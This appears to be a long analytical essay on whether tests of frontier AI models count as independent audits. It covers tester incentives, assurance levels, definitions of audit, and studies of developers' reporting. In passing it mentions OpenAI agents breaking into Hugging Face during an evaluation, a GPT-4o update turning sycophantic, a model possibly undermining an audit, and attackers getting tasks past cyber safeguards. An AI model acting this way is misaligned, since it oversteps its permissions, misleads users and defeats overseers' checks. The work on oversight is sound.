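| Who pays? | The developer | The government | Donors | The rival |
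| Who selects the tester? | The developer | The institute offers, and the developer can usually refuse | The developer decides whom to admit | The two companies, by agreement |
| Who sets scope and methods? | The developer, or both sides in the contract | The institute, within the access it gets | The nonprofit, within the access it gets | The rival, within the agreement |
| Who has editorial control? | Usually the developer | Mostly the institute | Depends on the access agreement | The rival, for its own report |
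| What is at stake for the tester? | The next contract | Continued access, and perhaps later jobs in industry | Continued access, and perhaps later jobs in industry | A competitor's reputation, and its own |

Trajectory Labs, a contracted firm, attacked Opus 5's cyber safeguards for Anthropic. It got one forbidden task past them, and Anthropic reported this, so a paid tester can find a fault and see it published. But the fault was small, and outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would have been as open about a large one. Work like this is part of the developer's self-audit unless the contract lets the firm choose its methods and publish its findings. A reader can't answer any of the five questions about the four unnamed organisations that tried to get past Astra's safeguards.

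A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and UK AISI has written up its own findings. But it does depend on the developer for access. Anthropic could decline to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, so an institute that expects to need permission again has some reason to stay on good terms. A government may also want AI companies to invest in its country. These pressures seem milder than dependence on a fee.

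The unpaid nonprofit is the hardest case to classify. Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but early access is still valuable to an organisation whose research and reputation depend on testing the newest models. The developer can also limit the work without interfering with the conclusions. SecureBio had only four business days with Astra, and whatever the financial terms were, a tester with so little time may not find the worst problem. Calling this a self-audit would be misleading, since the developer neither runs nor grades the tests, but calling it independent would also be an overstatement.

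A rival developer gains from finding faults in a model, whereas a contractor has a reason to go easy on it. In mid-2025, Anthropic ran its own alignment tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and both companies published their findings that August. However, each company knew that the other was writing a report about its models, which might have encouraged both to be polite. A developer's in-house tests may also favour its own models if it has spent months fixing the problems those tests reveal.

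Neither half of the exchange was a self-audit under the relational definition, since each company tested models it hadn't built. It wasn't release testing either, because all the models were already public. The exchange was unusually informative about how one developer's methods work on another's models, but it depended on both competitors being willing to take part.

### Whether paid auditors will go easy

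The most serious worry about payment is that it could ruin even a well-designed system of outside audits. Scholl makes this argument in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, against a proposal by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Under the proposal, the government would set safety standards and license private verification organisations. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these organisations, and those that earned it would get partial protection from legal liability.

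Scholl compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business at once, whereas the penalties for laxity were years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. These agencies had government certification too. Scholl expects AI verifiers to meet the minimum standard and then compete on speed and cost.

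There is good evidence that people favor lenient auditors when they can choose who audits them. Raji and colleagues review studies of car emissions testing in which owners who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one, and are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. They report similar patterns in credit ratings and accounting.

The comparison fits Freedman's proposal better than it fits current testing. A developer today doesn't need a pass from SecureBio or UK AISI to release a model, so it gains little by shopping around for a friendly tester and can choose to have no tester at all. It would gain much more from shopping around if a certificate brought legal protection. The pressure for speed already exists, though, as SecureBio's four days suggest.

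*Pooled funding* is the most direct reply. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. On their 2025 figures, a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

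The best evidence for this comes from environmental auditing. In a two-year randomised trial, auditors were more accurate when their pay came from a common pool that the government distributed than when the firm under audit paid them. Research on financial auditing and credit ratings supports the claim that client payment causes problems more clearly than the claim that a common pool solves them. Leniency may also be harder to detect in audits of language models, because a second inspector can measure a factory's emissions again, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

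Scholl also objects to one version of this reply, in which auditors are assigned at random. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive better testing. A fund that chose assessors on merit might avoid the problem, because assessors would compete to impress the fund instead of the developer. This only works if the people running the fund can recognise good testing. The developer would still control access to the model, and if contributions are voluntary, a fund that upsets its contributors may lose them.

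Pooling assessment fees wouldn't remove every financial tie, since a testing firm might also sell a developer consulting or security work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists a ban on such cross-selling as a possible safeguard. The evidence, which comes from finance, is mixed. One study found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor in future. Another found that cross-selling had no effect on the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets, although it could make them cheaper.

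*Disclosure of financial ties* is easier to introduce. Critics of pymetrics could object to the phrase "third-party audit" because they knew who had funded the study and where its authors worked. But disclosure doesn't change what the tester stands to gain, and readers may not know how far to discount a result. Raji and colleagues review studies of auditor independence that cover cross-selling, selection, payment and length of service. None tests whether disclosing a tie makes an auditor more accurate. The main reason for disclosure is that without it nobody can answer the first and last of the five questions.

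*Cooling-off periods* would make testers wait before joining a company they had evaluated. The evidence for them is again indirect. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt with clients directly. Both results suggest that familiarity affects judgement, but they don't show whether the hope of a job does. Evidence on a related remedy, making auditors rotate, is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new lead auditor arrived, possibly because the new auditor caught old mistakes.

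The Frontier Model Forum says that people with both testing skills and deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity are scarce, and some of them might avoid testing altogether if a long waiting period closed off jobs at the leading companies. A narrower rule could be enough for testers who already hold shares in a developer. They could work only on other companies' models until they are able to sell.

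## Reserving the word audit for checks against a standard

A test may still not be an audit even if the tester has no financial or career stake in the developer. SecureBio's score for Astra is a useful outside measurement, but a score alone doesn't confirm OpenAI's claims or show whether the company followed a rule. Some writers would therefore define an audit by the kind of check it is, requiring criteria, evidence, an examiner qualified to judge that evidence, and a conclusion that other people can rely on. On this view, most release evaluations aren't audits, whoever runs them.

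### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out this view in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They use *evaluation* for any work that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and *assessment* for work that involves evaluation, verification or both. An *audit* is a narrower kind of assessment, in which "a qualified party" systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both.

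An outsider who reran HealthBench on Astra, for example, would only be verifying OpenAI's scores. An auditor would also examine how OpenAI configured the test, what records it kept and how it catches mistakes, and then tell readers how far to trust the scores.

This general definition doesn't require the qualified party to be an outsider. Brundage and colleagues add that requirement for *frontier AI auditing*, which must be done by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Their term covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. A capable internal team could therefore carry out an audit in the general sense but not a frontier AI audit, so anyone who cites the paper on whether insiders can audit needs to specify which definition they mean.

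The general definition also lets an auditor check the developer's own statements, even where no external standard exists, as long as those statements are specific enough to be true or false.

An older and stricter definition comes from ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit rules for AI. Carrier and Brown (2021), in *Taxonomy*, borrow it from financial accounting. An audit needs certified practitioners, rules written by a third party, independence, a written report for the public, and legal liability for auditors who wrongly declare that a company complies. The rules must also be binary, so the auditor can only find that the company complies or doesn't. "All employees must complete the training" is binary, but the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI are not, so a check against them would count as what Carrier and Brown call assurance, a slightly less strict service.

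In 2021 they thought that most services examining AI systems were at best assessments or consulting, whatever they were called. ForHumanity also certifies practitioners and licenses auditing organisations, so it has an interest in a definition that requires certification. The requirement may still be a good one, but almost none of the checks that developers or outsiders now run on a language model before release would meet the full list.

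OpenAI's virology test for Astra was a careful release evaluation, but it wasn't an audit. It had a criterion (the warning line), evidence (Astra's answers) and, presumably, competent staff. An auditor would also ask whether OpenAI chose the line before it saw Astra's score, whether it ran the test as described, on the version it released, and whether it followed its own risk framework after Astra crossed the line. Readers of the system card have only OpenAI's word on these points.

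### The four assurance levels

The general definition of an audit doesn't specify how much effort an auditor must make. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how confident an auditor is and what the auditor had to take on trust. A level measures confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

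At *AAL-1*, or limited assurance, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They also see a few internal documents about the system and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They largely accept the company's formal statements, such as its account of how it trained the model, without verifying them. This level of audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but it can't detect deliberate concealment.

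At *AAL-2*, or moderate assurance, auditors examine one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They get a partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and the company's full safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe. They also interview people in several departments. They rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that their samples are representative, so they could miss a secret training run.

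At *AAL-3*, or high assurance, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Auditors can inspect the weights and training data of every model, read relevant internal communications, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They directly verify all the important parts of the safety case. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the company's records of its computing power are good enough. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

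At *AAL-4*, or very high assurance, auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs record what the computers are doing, and auditors may destroy samples of hardware to look for hidden modifications. Auditors should be able to find even fairly small secret training runs. The main remaining risk is an evasion technique that nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control and suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

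| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

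The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Why the best practice is at level 1

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It also saw unredacted material, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues consider this among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them were at METR, so METR had some stake in the classification, but the review does seem to fit the description of AAL-1.

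The paper rates the best practice no higher because outsiders could see so little. As of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Even in the deepest collaborations the paper identifies, outsiders got only a chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, limited internal documentation, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers often changed their systems afterwards without letting outsiders reassess them. The paper identifies no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

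Access may have improved slightly since then, given that Apollo Research could read some of Astra's chain of thought. But Apollo and SecureBio each had only a few days with the model, which is short even for AAL-1 and far less than the months that AAL-2 requires.

Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it adds meaningful evidence to a company's self-assessment. That is a fair reason to want the work, but a weaker reason to call it an audit. The paper describes an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. If a developer announces that outsiders have audited its model, few people will ask at what level.

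The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are partly technical. One is that an auditor at these levels must be confident that the company hasn't left out anything important, and it's very hard to prove that something doesn't exist. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safety feature with a small change. Rewards for whistleblowers might help, as would better methods of accounting for computing power. The model itself might eventually try to undermine the audit, and then honest staff wouldn't be enough.

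Another obstacle is that the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret. In principle, a company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but current methods are too inefficient to use at scale. Another technique runs tests inside a protected part of a chip, so that the tester can't see the model and the developer can't see the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

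Even a complete and secure audit starts to go out of date as soon as the company changes something. An auditor at the higher levels would need automatic monitoring that detects important changes and prompts a new examination. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should invalidate the old conclusion.

### Governance, models and applications

An audit doesn't have to examine a model. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity and communicating the results. The entity can be a system, an organisation or a process. For language models, they propose three layers of auditing.

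- A *governance audit* examines the developer. Auditors look at its procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities, and assemble a record of how the model came about. They need access to staff, facilities and documents. The full report goes to the company's management and directors, and usually stays private.
- A *model audit* examines the model after its initial training and before anyone builds products on it. Auditors test characteristics such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract private training data. For truthfulness they might use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas.
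- An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, such as a hiring tool. Auditors check whether its intended function is legal and ethical, and then monitor its effects over time.

The model audit looks much like a release evaluation. A developer could run the same 817 questions and get the same score. Mökander and colleagues would count the test in their scheme only if an outsider ran it, because they want independent third parties to conduct all three audits.

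The three kinds of audit are also meant to inform each other. For example, if a model audit finds that a model often gives false medical answers, a company building a health chatbot on it needs to know. A governance audit can then check whether the developer has a plan for learning about problems with the chatbot after launch.

Brundage and colleagues treat the whole company as the most important thing to audit. They would have the lead auditor examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Their scheme is narrower than the three layers because it leaves out companies that only build products on other people's models. But it covers the developer more thoroughly, including models the public never uses. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an audit of OpenAI's public products wouldn't have covered that.

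A sound test can leave a claim about the company unchecked. Suppose Anthropic claimed that criminals couldn't get hold of Opus 5's most dangerous hacking abilities. Trajectory Labs' roughly 100 hours of attacks on the model's cyber safeguards would be relevant evidence. But even if the contractor had made no mistakes and had failed to complete any forbidden task, the claim could still be false, because someone might steal the weights and run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, or an employee might misuse the "helpful-only" version. To check the claim, an auditor would need to know how Anthropic stores the weights, who can use which version, and whether the company would notice a theft. At least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

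Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an *abstraction error*, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part. In the theft example, a company has a secure product but protects its secrets poorly. An auditor might also judge a company by its best-behaved model when the company runs a riskier one internally. The company might change a filter or add a tool after the test, so the tested set-up no longer matches the live one. Parts that are safe separately might also be dangerous together, as when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and sends them from different accounts.

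Narrow audits are still useful. A whole-company audit is expensive, and someone who only wants to know whether a filter works doesn't need one. But the conclusion of a narrow audit has to be limited to what was tested. "The safeguards withstood 100 hours of attack" is a fair summary of a good test, but "the company has its cyber risks under control" would need much more evidence.

### Whether insiders can audit

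The strongest argument for internal auditing is that insiders can see more and act sooner. Raji, Smart and colleagues made this argument in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), two years before Raji co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*. Outsiders usually examine a system once it is in use, when some harm may already have happened. Internal auditors can follow the work throughout development and compare the company's decisions with its own principles. The paper's framework has five stages that could apply to a language-model release roughly as follows.

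- *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the model is for and which of the company's principles and promises apply. For Astra, these might include the 2023 commitment to report on fairness and bias.
- *Mapping.* They find out who built each part, who made the important decisions and who might be affected.
- *Artifact collection.* They gather the paperwork, such as descriptions of the training data, test plans, and the reasons for dropping tests like OpenAI's protein-binding evaluation.
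- *Testing.* They probe the model for failures, concentrating on the risks they identified earlier.
- *Reflection.* They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, and recommend what the company should change before launch.

System cards mostly report work from the testing stage. The other stages could have changed Astra's card, because an auditor who started from the 2023 commitments would have asked about the missing bias tests, which a team that only ran the tests on its list might never have done.

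A company can also have a permanent internal audit function, which, according to Mökander and colleagues, reports directly to the board. Carrier and Brown consider such a function independent because rules govern its work. It checks results against an objective benchmark, and its recommendations go only to the board or to officers designated by the company's governance rules. But Carrier and Brown list internal audit separately from audit proper, which also requires a public report and liability to outsiders.

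Their use of "independent" is a little strained. They define it as receiving no money from the company except audit fees, and an employee's salary fits that definition only if it counts as a fee. The rules can make the auditor independent of the teams that built the model. This is worth having, but the auditor, the engineers and the executives still all depend on the company's success.

Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone isn't independent enough to give credible assurance. Mökander and colleagues call it an essential step towards informed design decisions but worry that internal auditors may collude with the people they audit, and that executives may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. They think both risks are greater when companies face strong competition and their technology is improving quickly, as with language models.

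Much of the disagreement seems to be about who needs to rely on the conclusion. A board can appoint its internal auditors, question them and read their full reports, so it may have good reason to trust them. The public can't do any of these things, so the same check could be an adequate audit for the board but offer very little assurance to a hospital considering the model.

The table applies the definitions to four checks. The last row is hypothetical, and some of the other classifications are debatable.

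| Check | Brundage and colleagues, audit in general | Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI audit | Mökander and colleagues | Carrier and Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's virology test of Astra | No, it is an evaluation | No | No, the tester isn't independent | No |
| An outsider's public rerun of HealthBench | Probably not, it only verifies one claim | No, it uses no private information | Probably | No |
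| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Yes | Yes, at AAL-1 | Probably | Probably not, it lacks binary rules |
| An internal team's check of release procedures for the board | Yes, if the team is qualified | No | An internal audit, insufficient alone | An internal audit, separate from a full audit |

### What system cards reveal about internal audit

Outsiders would have little reason to call an internal check an audit unless it met at least three conditions. The auditors need a reporting line that bypasses the people whose work they examine. They need criteria that those people can't change once the results arrive. And they must be able to deliver bad news without anyone softening or stopping it. The Astra and Opus 5 cards offer some evidence on each condition.

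OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a proper escalation route, but it advises the same leadership that decides whether to launch. An internal audit function could report past that leadership to the board. Readers also can't tell whether the people who wrote the internal report on Astra's safeguards were separate from those who built the safeguards.

The system cards are stronger on criteria. OpenAI has named thresholds in its risk framework and a published warning line for its virology test, but it wrote the framework, chose the line and can retire a test. An internal auditor could use criteria the company wrote if a dated record showed that nobody changed them after seeing the scores, but a number in a system card isn't such a record.

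Both cards also contain bad news, such as Opus 5's faults in conversations about self-harm and OpenAI's HealthBench correction. This is to the companies' credit, and it's evidence against the cynical view that developers publish only flattering results. But it shows only that the companies were willing to disclose these problems, not that an auditor could have insisted on disclosure if they had been unwilling. A reader would learn more if a company reported that its internal auditors had objected to part of the release and explained why it went ahead.

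So the cards show parts of what an internal audit would require but don't establish that one took place. OpenAI or Anthropic may have an internal audit function that meets all three conditions. If so, the company could easily name the function in the card, say whom it reports to and publish its conclusion.

### Auditing against thin standards

Critics can object that frontier AI has no standard worth auditing against. Brundage and colleagues largely accept this, acknowledging that there are no generally accepted criteria with enough detail and that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Companies generally must have some kind of safety policy, but in some places it needn't be detailed. The companies' own frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high, and their claims about safeguards are often vague.

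A developer could write an undemanding policy and then pass an audit against it. Suppose a company promises to "conduct red-teaming before major releases" and has two employees attack the model for an afternoon. An honest auditor would have to confirm that the company kept its promise. The company could then advertise a clean audit, and the public would probably be worse informed than if there had been no audit.

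Mökander and colleagues respond by distinguishing compliance audits from risk audits. A compliance audit checks a company or system against fixed rules. They think this alone can't give adequate assurance for language models, because the field moves too fast and a general-purpose model doesn't fit rules written for one industry. A risk audit is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. This would help with the undemanding policy, since a risk auditor could point out that an afternoon of red-teaming wasn't enough. But an open-ended search isn't really a check against a standard, so anyone who adopts this solution has to accept a looser definition of an audit.

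Brundage and colleagues keep the criteria and try to improve them. Auditors could combine regulations, international standards, good industry practice and the company's own commitments, and experts could write criteria for anything these don't cover. The auditors would choose their own measurements instead of only validating the company's. They could also register their questions and pass marks in advance, so that neither side could change them later. The goals would stay general and the methods would change with the technology, because rigid rules encourage companies to satisfy the rule instead of reducing the risk. An official body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Until that body exists, Brundage and colleagues want customers, investors and insurers to press companies to publish specific claims that an auditor can check.

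This reply is convincing for audits of specific claims. For example, an auditor with the logs could confirm or refute OpenAI's result from the test with the planted route without any agreed standard for AI safety.

It is less convincing for judgements about whether a company has done enough. To audit the decision that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch, somebody would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, and two competent auditors might reasonably disagree about that. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set the acceptable level in certain areas, but don't recommend a particular approach.

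They do suggest it would be useful to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If several qualified teams examined OpenAI's full file on Astra and mostly agreed about the safeguards, the criteria would probably be good enough to audit against, even if nobody had written them all down. If the teams disagreed, a verdict of "sufficient" would depend on which team the company had hired.

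## How research evaluations differ from release evaluations

Machine learning researchers use the word "audit" much more loosely than Brundage and colleagues do. They usually audit a model by probing it from outside, after release, to establish a general finding about its behavior. They rarely see private documents or interview the developer's staff, and no launch depends on what they find.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions several such audits. Some researchers showed that prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse stored work from earlier requests, can leak sensitive information. Others checked whether the model behind an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, was the one the provider advertised. They found that providers may serve a compressed version without disclosing it. Under the stricter definitions, this check is verification at most.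 But a release evaluation couldn't have caught the compressed version, because it tests a release candidate and the provider may serve a different model months later.

### Aims, timing and rewards

A release evaluation has to help someone make a decision by a deadline. Before launching Astra, OpenAI needed to know how much it could help with virology, and a more rigorous answer a year later would have been of little use. A research evaluation has to produce something that matters to people who may never use the model, such as a method for testing any model against a written rule.

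Tests before release can lead a developer to change a product before the public uses it, as when Anthropic rewrote the system prompt for Opus 5. Tests after release come too late for that, but they can cover the product people use, including later changes. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with users), which went against the company's published rules. No test of the original GPT-4o could have found this problem, but a test of the update might have.

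The rules for publication also differ. A developer largely decides what goes into its system card, while academics have to satisfy reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers that omit its 16-question checklist. The questions include whether the claims match the results, whether the paper discusses its limitations, and whether others could reproduce the experiments. The organisers tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Researchers fill in the checklist themselves, so it is also a self-assessment, but reviewers can compare the answers with the paper.

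A developer's staff generally want the launch to go ahead, so they have some reason to hope for reassuring results. Academics benefit more from surprising results, and a finding that models mostly behave as promised isn't very surprising. These biases often point in opposite directions, so a fault that a developer reports in its own model deserves extra weight, as does a clean result from a known critic.

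### Testing models against their developers' rules

Ahmed and colleagues, from Stanford and Virginia Tech, asked whether models follow the rules that their own developers publish. OpenAI's rules, for example, call for most refusals to be a single sentence without preaching. The researchers propose that, at a minimum, a developer's model should follow the developer's rules as judged by the model itself. They call this *three-way consistency* because it compares the rules, the model's answers and the same model's judgements of those answers. The design is clever because a company can't easily complain that a critic invented the standard or chose a hostile judge.

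They split the rules into 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google, then built the test in four steps.

- GPT-4.1 thought up situations in which a model might break a given rule, and wrote prompts for each.
- GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and rated the answers from 1 to 5. It used the ratings to look for more promising situations over three rounds.
- The researchers kept 20 prompts for each statement, or 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand.
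- Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each answer complied.

On three-way consistency, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The gaps between companies are hard to interpret because each company's model was tested against a different set of rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 research paper on Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, so a low score for a later Gemini model doesn't show that Google broke a promise about Gemini.

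The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is under 6 percentage points, but two judges could differ by more than 9 points on the same model and rules. GPT-4.1, the strictest judge, also marked OpenAI's answers. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet still leads GPT-4.1 by 84% to 79% in what appear to be averages over all three judges.

GPT-4.1's part in writing the test is a bigger concern. In the main text, Ahmed and colleagues say they chose prompts that covered the full range of ratings. But the algorithm in their appendix first takes prompts on which GPT-4.1's answer scored below 3. If they followed the algorithm, they selected for GPT-4.1's failures, which would make the test unusually hard for OpenAI's model. Either way, the percentages don't measure how often a model breaks the rules in ordinary use.

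The results for individual rules are more informative. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, a model should give a disclaimer and generic advice, without detail about what the advice is for. In one prompt, a user asks for CPR instructions for a friend who is unconscious beside a swimming pool, with an ambulance on its way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 all gave the instructions, and every judge marked the responses as non-compliant. Most people would surely want a model to break the rule here. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the rule's wording is at fault, a useful finding for OpenAI that a compliance score alone would not show.

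They also asked three people to label 60 answers and measured how far the labels agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of raters scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Ahmed and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when most answers comply. For example, if two people each mark 90% of answers as compliant, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the model judges were right. On average, the judges agreed with each person slightly more than the other two people did, but the people agreed little with each other beyond chance.

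Ahmed and colleagues spent about $60 generating text for SpecEval and $25 judging it, not counting their own time. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even an AAL-1 audit would cost thousands of times as much. The researchers also shared their prompts, answers and ratings, so a sceptic at OpenAI could check every verdict. SpecEval has outside testers, stated criteria and a public method, which is more than many release evaluations have. However, the researchers had no private evidence, so they could find that a model broke a rule but not why.

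### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' reports with outside research on a much larger scale. It covers 186 reports that developers published with a model and 248 sources published after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced 17 about their own models. In the other 20, developers reported results for both their own models and other companies'. The searches ran from July to October 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

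Reuel and colleagues scored each source from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven subjects. A 0 means the source reported no evaluation, and a 1 means it made a vague statement such as "We check for X". A 2 means it reported a concrete result but said too little about the method, and a 3 means it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result properly. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could also get a 1 for technical facts that help readers estimate the cost, such as the type of chip.

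| Subject | Release reports scoring 0 | Average score of companies' release reports | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
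| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

Across all subjects, developers averaged 0.77 on their own models and third parties averaged 2.64. Developers still gave less detail after statistical adjustment for the year, the type of organisation and whether the model was open. Reuel and colleagues say this gap holds for all seven subjects, but they found no third-party results on working conditions, so the two groups can't be compared on that subject.

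Google averaged 1.30 in its release reports, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored 0 on every subject. Universities averaged 0.77, and companies and nonprofits both averaged 0.56.

Reporting on environmental costs has clearly declined. The average fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the earlier figure covers only four models. Reuel and colleagues also find a decline for bias, but the quarterly figures are less clear. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Their comparisons of each developer with its own past are better evidence, because they can't be explained by a change in which companies released models. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release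 in the data.

### Who counts as a third party

These figures depend on definitions. Reuel and colleagues sort results by who built the tested model. If Google published a test of both Gemini and Claude for stereotypes, the Gemini results would count as first-party and the Claude results as third-party. This matches the relational definition, under which Anthropic's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models weren't a self-audit. But a company that publishes a comparison can choose a test on which its own model does well, so its results on a rival's model are not disinterested, even though they are independent of the rival.

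The scheme has no second-party category, so a published study by a paid contractor would presumably count as third-party. It separates a developer's release reports from its later research, so Anthropic's 2023 paper on discrimination in hypothetical decisions would probably count as a first-party study from after release. But Shieh and Monroe-White appear to have counted the paper as part of a release-time self-audit.

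Reuel and colleagues also looked at cooperative reports by evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but left them out because the reports cover subjects outside the seven, such as biosecurity. As a result, the researchers never had to decide whether an invited tester is a third party.

Leaving the reports out makes sense for a study of social impacts, but it limits what the averages mean. The dataset excludes much of the outside testing that happens before a release, and the scores don't count developers' own work on other dangers. OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking and virology skills, for example, would add nothing to the system card's score. Comparing 0.77 with 2.64 therefore doesn't show how good system cards are in general.

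### How much of the gap is real

Even for social impacts, the scores for research and release evaluations aren't directly comparable. Reuel and colleagues scored each of the 186 release reports on all seven subjects, and about two-thirds of the 1,302 scores were zeros. They seem to have scored third-party evaluations only on the subjects those evaluations covered, so a system card would get a zero for omitting carbon emissions, but a paper on toxic language would not.

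The quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for release reports alone. This is lower than the 0.77 apparently because that figure includes what developers published later. Without the zeros, the average for release reports rises to about 1.7. By this estimate, a little over half of the gap with third parties comes from developers reporting nothing, and the rest comes from less detailed descriptions of the tests they did report.

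The selection of sources probably explains some of the remainder. Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party papers by subject and kept only those that had passed peer review. Reviewers tend to reject papers that don't explain their methods, so many of the worst candidates would have been excluded before anyone scored them. Developers' blog posts and press releases counted without any similar filter. Third-party leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, also didn't need peer review.

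A single outside study can also count many times. The roughly 2,700 third-party results come from 231 sources, an average of about 12 per source, and half of them concern sensitive content. One careful paper that tests 30 models for toxic language could therefore affect the average more than several weak papers on privacy.

Finally, the scores measure detail, not quality, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A poor test described clearly could get a 3, while an excellent one summarised in a sentence would get a 1 or a 2.

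None of this changes the share of release reports that have no information on a subject, which ranges from 50% to 92%. This is the most important result because a hospital choosing a model on launch day has only the release documents. Developers sometimes fill the gaps later, but by then many customers will already have chosen a model. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release, and information on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half.

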